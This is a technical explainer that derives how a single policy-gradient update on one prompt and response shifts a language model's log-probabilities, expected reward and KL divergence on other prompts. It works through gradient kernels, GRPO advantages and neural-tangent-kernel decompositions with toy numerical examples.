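# How one policy-gradient update changes a language model's log-probabilities on other prompts and responses

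## Prompts, responses and the policy-gradient step

A large language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible continuation of a prompt and sampling from those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, one way to train such a model, the model generates a response, a program or a second model scores it, and a training step makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The step changes the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions) that determine its output. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a step on one prompt and response also shifts the probabilities of responses to other prompts. The updated pair is the prompt and response used in the training step. An observed pair is any prompt and response for which we compare the response's probability before and after the step.

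Rewarding a model's answers to one maths problem can change its answers to others. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, on a single problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the answer key (12.8) and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 72.8%, compared with 73.6% after training on 1,209 problems.

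Much of that gain had little to do with mathematics. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model only for giving a final answer, right or wrong, in a form the checker could read, accuracy rose by about 29 points. The best checkpoint also came after roughly 12,000 parameter updates, and the training objective included an added term that encouraged varied output. The result shows that training on one prompt can change behaviour on many others, but it does not isolate the effect of a single step.

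Later experiments found similar spillover and raised similar doubts about what spills over. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one prealgebra problem, and its biology score rose from 5.1 to 51.7. Putting a worked example of the same problem in the prompt, without training, raised the score to 40.3, so the original model probably scored low because it was not answering in the expected way. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found in a small run on physics problems that the model improved on new problems because more of its answers finished within the length limit. The share of finished answers that were correct stayed flat.

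The spillover does not require a correct answer on the training problem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on one problem at a time, with a reward based on the model's own confidence. The model's highest-reward answers to the training problems were mostly wrong, yet its answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. The paper attributes this to training having sharpened the model's existing preferences everywhere, which happened to favor the right answers on those two problems.

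To say anything more exact about such effects, one has to start with a single step and with the probability it changes.

### The probability of a response

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, the network computes one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

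p(v) = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

Here zᵥ is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For a three-token vocabulary with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Since the probabilities must add up to one, raising a single logit lowers the probability of every other token.

The model samples a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response y is therefore a product with one factor per token, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

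π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

The letter π stands for the policy, the usual name in reinforcement learning for the model in training, and T is the number of tokens. Such products shrink very quickly. If every token in a 1,000-token response has probability 0.9, the response as a whole has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is much easier to work with:

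log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A three-token response with token probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has probability 0.1. Its log-probability is −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39 = −2.30. Differences in log-probability correspond to ratios of probability, so increasing a response's log-probability by 0.1 multiplies its probability by about 1.105, whatever its initial probability.

### The score

Write θ for the list of all the model's parameters. The score of a response is the gradient of its log-probability with respect to those parameters:

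g = ∇θ log π(y | x)

The score is a vector with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the log-probability changes as that parameter increases, and the vector points in the direction that raises the log-probability fastest. Because the log-probability is a sum over tokens, the score is too.

Averaged over responses that the model itself samples for a prompt, the score is exactly zero. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the short proof. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity, so π(y | x) times the score equals ∇θ π(y | x). Summing over all possible responses gives

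Σ_y π(y | x) g = Σ_y ∇θ π(y | x) = ∇θ Σ_y π(y | x) = ∇θ 1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to one whatever the parameters are.

For example, a toy model could have one parameter θ and two possible responses, a right one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. The score of the right response is 1 − p, and that of the wrong response is −p. If p is 0.25, the scores are 0.75 and −0.25, and their average, weighted by probability, is 0.25 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0. The average score is also zero in a real model, so no small change of parameters can raise the log-probability of every response to a prompt.

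### REINFORCE and the baseline

The basic policy-gradient rule is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced for small networks with random outputs. For one sampled response it reads

Δθ = ηA g, with A = r − b

Here Δθ is the change in the parameters, η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size, r is the reward, and b is a reference value called the baseline. The difference A is the advantage. When it is positive, the step moves along the score and makes the response more probable, and when it is negative, the step moves the opposite way. Williams also covered the case in which a single reward arrives after a series of choices, with one score term for each choice. This case includes a language model that receives a reward only at the end of its response.

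Williams proved that the average REINFORCE step, with the same learning rate η for every parameter, equals η times the gradient of the expected reward. This holds for any baseline b that does not depend on the sampled response, because subtracting b changes the average step by ηb times the average score, which is zero.

The baseline does change the effect of each individual sample. Take the toy model with p = 0.25, and give the right response a reward of 1 and the wrong one a reward of 0. Without a baseline, a right response moves θ by 0.75η and a wrong response does nothing. With a baseline of 0.25, a right response moves θ by 0.56η, and a wrong response moves it by 0.06η, also upward, since making the wrong response less likely makes the right one more likely. The average step is 0.19η in both cases, but the baseline cuts the variance of the step by more than half. Baselines are used because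 this makes training less noisy. As a side effect, wrong responses, which would otherwise leave the model unchanged, now produce updates that also affect other prompts.

### The GRPO advantage

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used way of choosing the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper alternative to training a second network to predict rewards. For each prompt the model samples a group of G responses, known as rollouts, and the advantage of rollout i is

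Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Consider four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the differences from the mean are 0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure. The standard deviation is 0.433 if we divide the sum of squared differences by four before taking the square root, and 0.5 if we divide by three. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* does not specify which divisor to use.

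| Calculation | Rollout with reward 1 | Each rollout with reward 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group mean | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO, standard deviation 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| GRPO, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| Reward minus mean of the other three | 1.00 | −0.33 |

The last row uses the leave-one-out baseline. The ordinary group mean includes the rollout's own reward, which strictly speaking breaks Williams's condition. Leaving that reward out fixes this, but as Lambert shows, it only multiplies the mean-subtracted advantages by G/(G − 1), which is 4/3 here. In every row, the success has three times the weight of a single failure, and the four advantages add up to zero.

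Dividing by the standard deviation is more contentious, because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. One failure among eight rollouts gets an advantage of −2.65 under the first convention, while each of the seven successes gets only 0.38. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division. Dropping it weakens the signal from hard problems on which only one or two rollouts succeed. If all rollouts earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the policy-gradient step.

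The full GRPO objective also caps how far repeated updates can push a response, penalizes drift from a reference model, and divides by response length. The cap has no effect on the first update after sampling. Without the penalty, that update is an average of terms Aᵢgᵢ, each divided by the length of its response. Folding these constants into A gives the simple form Δθ = ηA g for plain gradient ascent, but optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient first.

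### Comparing directions and predicting small changes

The inner product and cosine similarity connect this step to other responses. The inner product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, so (3, 4) · (4, 3) = 12 + 12 = 24. It is positive if the vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero if they are at right angles and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. Its size also grows with the vectors' lengths, and dividing by both lengths removes that dependence. The result is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. Both vectors in the example have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (2025) uses the cosine similarity of features from the model's final layer to compare how different responses would steer an update.

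A first-order Taylor expansion predicts how much a function changes after a small move by treating the function as a straight line:

f(θ + Δθ) ≈ f(θ) + ∇θ f(θ) · Δθ

The expansion's error grows roughly with the square of the move in θ. In the toy model at p = 0.25, the log-probability of the right response has slope 0.75. For a move of 0.1, the expansion predicts a rise of 0.075, and the true rise is 0.074. For a move of 1, it predicts 0.75, and the true rise is 0.64. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies the same expansion to the log-probability of a whole response, with an error bound that also grows with the response's length.

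In the expansion, f can be the log-probability of any observed pair (x′, y′), not only the one whose response was just rewarded in training. If the pair has score g′, the update changes its log-probability by about ηA g · g′, which is derived in the next section.

For some policies, that inner product is always zero between different prompts. The tabular softmax policy in Jamieson's lecture *Policy Gradient Methods, the NPG, CPI & TRPO*, for example, has a separate parameter for every combination of situation and action, so an update in one situation leaves the others unchanged. A language model shares parameters across prompts, and *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) attributes the cross-prompt part of an update to this sharing.

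### Supervised fine-tuning as the case A = 1

Much of the evidence on how training examples influence one another comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate responses that a person or another model has supplied. Training maximises the log-probability of the supplied response, and the gradient of that log-probability is the score. One step is therefore

Δθ = ηg

which is the REINFORCE step with A = 1. *DeepSeekMath* lists supervised fine-tuning in just this way, with a coefficient that is always 1. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) reads the same step as a reward of 1 with a baseline of zero, and proposes using the model's current probability of success as the baseline instead, which shrinks the step on examples the model already handles well.

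For a given response, the two methods thus differ only in the multiplier. They usually also differ in where the response comes from. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes fine-tuning as policy-gradient training on a teacher's responses, which may include ones the model would almost never produce. The score need not average to zero over a teacher's responses. It does average to zero over the model's own responses, so fine-tuning on all of them, good and bad alike, would on average produce no change.

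Suppose the model writes N responses and a checker keeps only the N₊ correct ones. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that fine-tuning on the correct ones moves the parameters in the same direction as REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline; the two steps differ only by the factor N₊/N. With the four rollouts above, this fine-tuning would use the one success and ignore the three failures, while GRPO would also push down the log-probability of each failure.

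## Deriving the effect of one update on another log-probability

A REINFORCE step on the pair (x, y) moves the parameters by

Δθ = ηA g

where g is the score of y at x. The log-probability of another response y′ at another prompt x′ depends on the same parameters, so we can expand it around their old values:

log π_new(y′ | x′) = log π_old(y′ | x′) + g′ · Δθ + ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ + …

Here g′ is the score of the observed pair. H is the Hessian of its log-probability, a square matrix of second derivatives that records how fast each entry of g′ changes as each parameter changes. The dots stand for third-order and higher terms. Moving the old log-probability to the left and substituting the step for Δθ gives

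Δ log π(y′ | x′) = ηA g · g′ + ½ η²A² gᵀ H g + …

The inner product in the first term is the gradient kernel, K = g · g′. Dropping everything after that term leaves the influence formula:

Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ ηA K

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) derives a formula of this kind for supervised classifiers and extends it to language models. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) proves the version that includes an advantage.

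The main part of the remainder is ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ, which grows with the square of the learning rate, so halving η halves the first term and quarters this one. It also contains A², so rewarding a response and penalising it equally strongly produce the same second-order change. Ren argues that the remainder is negligible when the learning rate is small and the gradients are bounded. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, gives similar reasons for a version averaged over all training prompts. These arguments show how the remainder scales, but its size in a real model has to be measured.

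We can check the formula on the one-parameter model from the previous section. Suppose a second prompt x′ has two responses that depend on the same θ, and the right one currently has probability 0.6. The scores at x′ are then 0.4 for the right response and −0.6 for the wrong one. At x, the right response has probability 0.25 and score 0.75. For a step on that response, K is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 with the right response at x′ and 0.75 × (−0.6) = −0.45 with the wrong one. With A = 1 and η = 0.1, the formula predicts changes of +0.030 and −0.045 in log-probability. The exact changes are +0.0293 and −0.0457. They differ from the predictions by the remainder, which is about −0.0007 for both responses because both log-probabilities have a second derivative of −0.24.

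### Several samples in one step

A real training step usually averages over many samples. If the batch has N of them, with advantages Aₖ and scores gₖ, the step is Δθ = (η/N) Σₖ Aₖgₖ, and the same substitution gives

Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ (η/N) Σₖ Aₖ gₖ · g′

Each sample contributes its own kernel with the observed pair, weighted by its own advantage. When the observed pair is itself sample j of the batch, one of these terms is its kernel with itself:

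Δ log π(yⱼ | xⱼ) ≈ (η/N) (Aⱼ ‖gⱼ‖² + Σ_k≠j Aₖ gₖ · gⱼ)

In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) derive this split for individual tokens and call the second part the coupling term. Their weights Aₖ include clipping and similar corrections.

The self-term has the same sign as the sample's advantage, but the coupling term can have either sign and can be larger in magnitude. Suppose a response has advantage 1 and a kernel value of 4 with itself, and the batch also contains two responses with advantage −1, each with a kernel value of 3 with the first. The self-term contributes 4 and the coupling term −6, so the first response becomes less probable despite its positive advantage.

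### The sign of the effect

For a single updated pair, the direction of the change depends only on the signs of A and K. The toy model can produce all four sign combinations if we also allow a step that penalises the wrong response at x, whose score is −0.25. The table uses η = 0.1 and advantages of 1 and −1.

| Advantage A | Kernel K | Step at x | Response observed at x′ | Predicted change in log-probability |
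|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive (0.30) | reward the right response | right | +0.030 |
| positive | negative (−0.45) | reward the right response | wrong | −0.045 |
| negative | positive (0.15) | penalise the wrong response | wrong | −0.015 |
| negative | negative (−0.10) | penalise the wrong response | right | +0.010 |

If K is zero, the step has no first-order effect on the observed response, whatever the advantage. Ren similarly sorts pairs of training examples into interchangeable pairs, which carry nearly the same information; orthogonal pairs, which barely affect each other; and contradictory pairs, where learning one example makes the model less confident on the other. In one demonstration with handwritten digits, a single large step on an image of a 4 made a classifier more likely to label an image of a 9 as a 4, but hardly changed its predictions for an image of a 0.

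Nguyen and colleagues focus mainly on the second row of the table when both responses are correct. In that case, rewarding a correct solution to one problem lowers the log-probability of a correct solution to another, which they call negative interference. They arrange the kernels between all pairs in a matrix and note that negative interference could not happen if every off-diagonal entry were zero. Such a matrix would also prevent helpful transfer between problems, at least to first order.

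Calculating K for a large model takes a lot of compute, so Nguyen and colleagues measure changes in log-probability instead. If every advantage is at most C in absolute value, then to first order |K| is at least |Δ log π| / (ηC), so a large measured change implies a large |K|. A small change could come from either a small |K| or a small advantage.

### Symmetry and bounds

K is symmetric because g · g′ = g′ · g. If a step on the first pair raises the log-probability of the second by 0.03, then a step on the second, from the same parameters and with the same learning rate and advantage, raises the log-probability of the first by 0.03. In training, the two advantages usually differ, so the two effects can be very different even though K is the same.

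A pair's kernel with itself is g · g = ‖g‖², a sum of squares, so it is never negative and is zero only when the whole score is zero. This happens, for example, when every token in the response had probability one, because, as *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026) notes, such tokens add nothing to the score.

The same argument constrains a whole batch. If we multiply each sample's predicted change by its advantage and add up the results, we get

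Σⱼ Aⱼ Δ log π(yⱼ | xⱼ) ≈ (η/N) ‖Σₖ Aₖgₖ‖²

which is also never negative. Individual responses can move against their advantages, but to first order the advantage-weighted total cannot fall.

The size of K has an upper bound as well. For any number t, the squared length of g − t g′ is at least zero:

0 ≤ ‖g − t g′‖² = ‖g‖² − 2tK + t²‖g′‖²

If g′ is not zero, we can choose t = K/‖g′‖², and the inequality becomes 0 ≤ ‖g‖² − K²/‖g′‖². Rearranging it gives

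|K| ≤ ‖g‖ ‖g′‖

The bound on K is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which holds trivially when g′ is zero because K is then zero too. When both scores are nonzero, the ratio of K to its bound is, up to sign, their cosine similarity. So two pairs can have a small kernel because their scores are nearly orthogonal or because one of the scores has a small norm.

The bound allows another response to change more than the updated one. In the third row of the table, the penalised response has a kernel of 0.0625 with itself, so its log-probability falls by 0.006. The log-probability of the wrong response at x′ falls by 0.015, more than twice as much, because its score vector is longer.

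### Why an update cannot raise every response

Now keep the updated pair fixed and average K over responses y′ that the current model samples at x′. The vector g does not depend on y′, so we can take it outside the average:

E[K] = E[g · g′] = g · E[g′] = g · 0 = 0

The last step uses the zero average of the score from the previous section.

To first order, then, the probability-weighted average of the changes in log-probability at x′ is also zero, so an update at x cannot raise the log-probability of every response there. In the toy model, 0.6 × 0.030 − 0.4 × 0.045 = 0. If one response has probability 0.99 and its log-probability rises by 0.001, the log-probabilities of the remaining responses must fall by a weighted average of 0.099.

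This zero average holds only for the model's own current distribution. The average change over a fixed set of responses, such as a list of reference solutions, can be positive or negative. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, track correct responses sampled from the model before reinforcement learning. The average change over these responses need not be zero, both because only correct responses were selected and because the policy has changed since they were sampled.

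### What a baseline changes

By symmetry, K also averages to zero over the updated response y when the model samples y at x and the observed pair stays fixed. Changing the baseline therefore changes how individual samples affect other prompts but, to first order, not their average effect. With reward R and baseline b, one sample changes the observed log-probability by about η(R − b)K. Raising b by c changes this by −ηcK, which averages to −ηc E[K] = 0 over sampled responses.

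In the toy model, suppose the right response at x earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0, and look at the right response at x′:

| Baseline | Influence if the model samples the right response at x | Influence if it samples the wrong one | Expected influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300η | 0 | 0.075η |
| 0.25 | 0.225η | 0.025η | 0.075η |

The baseline spreads the same expected influence over more samples.

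*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes a common situation in which the expected influence does depend on the baseline. Training systems often generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. The responses may also come from a slightly older version of the model. To correct for these mismatches, the system multiplies each sample's contribution by an importance ratio, which is the sample's probability under the policy in training divided by its probability under the policy that generated it.

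With the full ratio, the average weighted score is still zero. But systems often clip the ratio so that a few samples do not dominate the step. The average weighted score can then be a nonzero vector m, and raising the baseline by c shifts the expected influence on the observed pair by −ηc m · g′. Han and Hu remove this dependence on the baseline by subtracting the average weighted score from each sample's weighted score, a correction they call score centering. They find that the group-mean baseline already makes this correction when the ratio covers a whole response. The group mean alone generally leaves a bias when each token has its own clipped ratio.

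### Expected reward at the other prompt

People who train models usually care more about how well a model answers x′ than about the log-probability of one particular answer. Write R(x′, y′) for the reward of a response there. The expected reward is

J(x′) = Σ_y′ π(y′ | x′) R(x′, y′)

Since the gradient of π(y′ | x′) equals π(y′ | x′) times g′, the gradient of J(x′) is E[R(x′, y′) g′]. Taking its inner product with the step ηA g gives

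ΔJ(x′) ≈ ηA E[R(x′, y′) K]

Because K averages to zero over responses at x′, the expectation is the covariance between reward and kernel, and adding a constant to every reward at x′ does not change it. With a positive advantage, expected reward at x′ rises when higher-reward responses there tend to have larger kernels with the updated response.

For rewards of 1 and 0, we can write this more concretely. If the model answers x′ correctly with probability p, then

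ΔJ(x′) ≈ ηA p(1 − p) × (average K of correct responses − average K of wrong responses)

In the toy model this is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.30 + 0.45) = 0.018, and the true rise in accuracy is 0.0179. For a given gap between the two averages, the effect is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero when the model almost always succeeds or fails. So an update may greatly increase the log-probability of a correct solution to a very hard problem with almost no effect on accuracy.

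Averaging over the updated response as well gives the expected effect of training on the prompt x:

E[ΔJ(x′)] ≈ η ∇J(x) · ∇J(x′)

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) define the influence of a training prompt on a test prompt as this inner product, without the factor η, in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*. Estimating it requires responses to both prompts, which are slow to generate. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, generating one batch of rollouts took about 320 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for the forward and backward passes. They therefore reuse responses that the model produced before training. They also divide the inner product by the norms of the two gradients to stop response length and success rate from distorting the comparison. The resulting cosine similarity is useful for ranking prompts, but it no longer predicts how much the reward will change.

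### How far the policy moves at the other prompt

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the divergence from a fair coin to one that lands heads 90% of the time is 0.51, and the divergence in the other direction is 0.37.

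For the old and new policies at x′, the definition becomes an average of log-probability changes with the sign reversed:

KL(π_old ‖ π_new) = −E[Δ log π(y′ | x′)]

The average is over responses from the old policy. The first-order part of each change is ηA K, which averages to zero, so only the remainder contributes. To find its average we need the average Hessian. Differentiating log π twice gives

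H = ∇²π / π − g′g′ᵀ

where g′g′ᵀ is the matrix of all products of two entries of g′. The average of the first part is the second derivative of the total probability, which is always 1, so that part vanishes. The average Hessian is therefore −F, where F = E[g′g′ᵀ] is called the Fisher information matrix. It follows that

KL(π_old ‖ π_new) ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ = ½ η²A² E[(g · g′)²] = ½ η²A² E[K²]

*Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) gives the general expansion up to the Fisher matrix term. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Melo, Abate and Gal, 2025) applies it to language models, averaging over the contexts in which the model picks its next token. In the toy model, E[K²] is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.2025 = 0.135, so the predicted KL is 0.000675, compared with an exact value of 0.00067.

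Individual log-probabilities thus change in proportion to the step, while the KL grows with its square, because the gains and losses at x′ cancel in the average and leave only a term in their squares. The KL is also at its minimum, zero, before the step, so its slope there must be zero in every direction. *LoGRA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the quadratic rule to control the size of training steps. It predicts the KL that a proposed step would cause on text from the training batch and rescales the step to fit a set budget. If the prediction is four times the budget, it halves the step.

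A small KL can therefore accompany a noticeable change in behaviour. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the covariance between reward and kernel gives, to leading order,

|ΔJ(x′)| ≤ (standard deviation of R at x′) × √(2 KL)

In the toy model the standard deviation is 0.49, so a KL of 0.000675 allows accuracy to change by up to 0.018, which is the change the formula predicted. Melo and colleagues warn that an update may also shift the policy a great deal while barely changing the objective. At a single prompt, this occurs when the kernels are large but unrelated to reward.

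The quadratic rule applies only when we measure the KL from the policy just before the update. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) derives how the KL changes for a single token when we measure it from a different policy μ, such as an older one that generated the samples. For whole responses, the first-order change in KL(μ ‖ π) is −ηA times the average of K over responses from μ, which need not be zero. If μ gives both toy responses at x′ a probability of 0.5, the same step raises KL(μ ‖ π) from 0.0204 to 0.0286, an increase about twelve times the KL between the policies before and after the step.

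### Log-probability and probability

A change in log-probability is a relative change. To turn it into a change in probability, we multiply by the probability itself:

Δπ(y′ | x′) ≈ π(y′ | x′) × ηA K

Suppose an update raises two log-probabilities by 0.1. A response with probability 0.5 rises to about 0.55, and one with probability one in a million rises to about 1.1 in a million. Someone sampling from the model would soon notice the first change but probably never the second. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) also analyses how one update shifts probability mass between tokens, starting from the change in each logit.

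This matters for language models because almost any specific long response is extremely improbable. What users notice is usually a whole class of responses, such as all the correct answers or all the answers in French. The expected-reward formula covers this case if we set R to 1 for responses in the class and 0 for the others. The probability P of the class then changes by

ΔP ≈ ηA P × (average K within the class)

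A class of responses can become noticeably more common even if every response in it stays unlikely. This can happen if the class already has some probability and its responses' kernels with the updated response tend to have the same sign.

The same factor of π appears when Nguyen and colleagues explain why reinforcement learning does little for rare correct answers. They write the gradient of a response's probability as π times its score, and conclude that REINFORCE reinforces likely responses much more than unlikely ones. This describes the average update, which is small for a rare response because the model seldom samples it. When the model does sample a rare response, the step is the full ηA g, with no factor of π.

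## What makes two gradients align: tokens, predictions and hidden features

The influence formula reduces two responses to a single number, the kernel K = g · g′, which is the dot product of two gradients with billions of entries each. To see why some pairs of responses have larger kernels than others, we can split each response into tokens and trace each token's gradient back through the network.

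### A sum over pairs of tokens

The score of a response is the sum of its token scores, g = Σₜ gₜ, where gₜ is the gradient of log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁). The kernel of two responses is therefore a double sum:

K = Σₜ Σₛ gₜ · g′ₛ

Here t runs over the T tokens of the updated response and s over the T′ tokens of the observed one. If both responses are 1,000 tokens long, there are a million such terms.

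How K grows with length depends on whether the terms agree in sign. If the average term is κ, then K = TT′κ, and doubling the length of either response doubles the kernel. For responses that the model samples itself, the terms largely cancel. Given the tokens before it, a token's score averages to zero, by the same proof as for whole responses. If we square K and average over independently sampled responses to the two prompts, all products of two different terms average to zero, which leaves

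E[K²] = Σₜ Σₛ E[(gₜ · g′ₛ)²]

The typical size of K then grows only like √(TT′). Faster growth requires some selection, for example if we look only at correct responses.

GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, as *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) writes out for a single update after sampling. A token in a 100-token response therefore has ten times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response with the same advantage. If both responses have the same average term κ with the observed response, they now have the same influence on it. If the terms cancel as they do for random samples, the longer response has about a third of the shorter one's influence. Cheng and colleagues instead divide by the number of tokens in the whole batch, so every token has the same weight before it is multiplied by the advantage, and longer responses contribute more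 terms.

Neither rule removes the effect of the observed response's length. If each token of a 1,000-token response gains 0.001 in log-probability, each token becomes only about 0.1% more probable, but the whole response becomes about 2.7 times as probable.

The advantage can also differ between tokens. In on-policy distillation, a student model generates responses and a teacher model scores every token. *Janus-MOPD* (2026), which studies students with several teachers, sets a token's advantage to the teacher's log-probability for it minus the student's. Each term in the double sum then has its own weight Aₜ.

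### The empirical neural tangent kernel

We now take one token from each response. Token o follows a context c, which consists of the prompt and the response so far, and token o′ follows a context c′. We write π and π′ for the model's next-token probabilities in the two contexts.

The parameters affect these probabilities only through the logits, so the chain rule splits a token's score into two parts:

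gₜ = Jᵀ r

The matrix J holds the derivative of every logit at c with respect to every parameter. The token residual r is the vector of derivatives of log π(o) with respect to the logits. (From here on, r means this vector, not the reward in the REINFORCE rule.) Since log π(o) = z_o − log Σᵤ exp(zᵤ), the derivative is 1 − π(o) for the logit of the sampled token o and −π(v) for the logit of any other token v. So r = e_o − π, where e_o has a 1 in the position of token o and zeros elsewhere. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the model samples the first token, the residual is (0.5, −0.3, −0.2).

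The inner product of the two token scores is then

g′ₛ · gₜ = r′ᵀ J′Jᵀ r = r′ᵀ Θ r

The matrix Θ = J′Jᵀ is the empirical neural tangent kernel. Its entry in row u and column v is the inner product of the gradient of logit u at c′ and the gradient of logit v at c, which is the rate at which logit u moves at c′ when a gradient step pushes up logit v at c. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, Θ has ten billion entries for each pair of contexts, but for a given pair of tokens only the single number r′ᵀ Θ r matters.

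Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel in 2018 to study infinitely wide networks. Tomihari recounts that in this limit, the kernel does not depend on the random initial parameters and stays constant throughout training. Real networks have finite width, and their kernel depends on the current parameters. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that this empirical kernel can change as the network adapts. Such changes matter for predictions over many steps, but the formula for a single step only needs Θ at the moment of the update.

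### Similarity, normalization and prediction gap

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse fine-tuning with a decomposition that covers all possible next tokens at c′ at once. With an advantage added, it reads

Δ log π′ ≈ ηA (I − 1π′ᵀ) Θ r

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. Ren calls the three factors normalization, similarity and prediction gap. It is easiest to read them from right to left. The prediction gap r is the push on the logits at c. (Ren writes it with the opposite sign because supervised training minimises a loss.) The similarity matrix Θ turns this push into changes in the logits at c′. The normalization factor then subtracts the average logit change, weighted by π′, from every entry, because raising all logits equally leaves the probabilities as they were.

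For a single observed token o′, we take the corresponding row of the normalization matrix. That row is e_o′ᵀ − π′ᵀ, which equals r′ᵀ, so the result is again r′ᵀ Θ r, with the normalization already included in the residual r′.

Each residual shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the corresponding token. If the sampled token has probability p, the length of r lies between 1 − p and √2 (1 − p). For p = 0.99 this is at most about 0.014, so training on the token barely changes other log-probabilities, and updates on other tokens barely change its own, however similar the contexts are. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) replaces the length of the residual with −log p, which is easier to obtain, and argues that the two are comparable. They are close for likely tokens, but at p = 0.001, −log p is 6.9, while the residual's length cannot exceed 1.42.

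### The output-layer proxy

Θ depends on every parameter, but the last layer's contribution to it is simple. A language model first condenses the context into a vector of hidden features, h. It then multiplies h by the output matrix W, which has one row per vocabulary token, to get the logits z = Wh.

The derivative of log π(o) with respect to the entry of W in row v and column j is r_v h_j. Multiplying the two tokens' gradients entry by entry and adding up gives

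Σ_v Σ_j r_v h_j r′_v h′_j = (h · h′)(r · r′)

If we ignore all other parameters, we get the output-layer proxy for a pair of tokens:

K ≈ (h · h′)(r · r′)

*ResRL* (2026) proves that the product splits this way for any loss that is a differentiable function of the logits. Ren derives the same formula by treating each context's feature vector as a free parameter, so that different contexts share only W. For whole responses, we sum the proxy over all pairs of tokens. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) gives the equivalent expression for a single response, whose output-layer gradient is residual times features, averaged over its tokens.

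The proxy needs only a forward pass and has two factors. The first measures how similarly the network represents the two contexts, and the second measures whether the two tokens push the vocabulary's logits in the same direction. If either factor is zero, neither token influences the other through the output layer.

### Same tokens and different tokens

Multiplying out the residuals gives

r · r′ = [o = o′] − π(o′) − π′(o) + Σ_v π(v)π′(v)

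where the bracket is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. For the same token o, we can rearrange this into

r · r′ = (1 − π(o))(1 − π′(o)) + Σ_{v≠o} π(v)π′(v)

Both parts are non-negative, so in the proxy, the residuals of two occurrences of the same token never oppose each other. Cheng and colleagues state the general expression correctly, but their formula for the same-token case contains only the first part. The missing sum is small when the two contexts favour different alternatives to o, but it can be as large as the first part when they favour the same one.

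For different tokens, the result can have either sign. The table shows some simple cases.

| Tokens | Predictions in the two contexts | r · r′ |
|---|---|---|
| Same | o has probability 0.1 in both; the same alternative has 0.9 in both | 1.62 |
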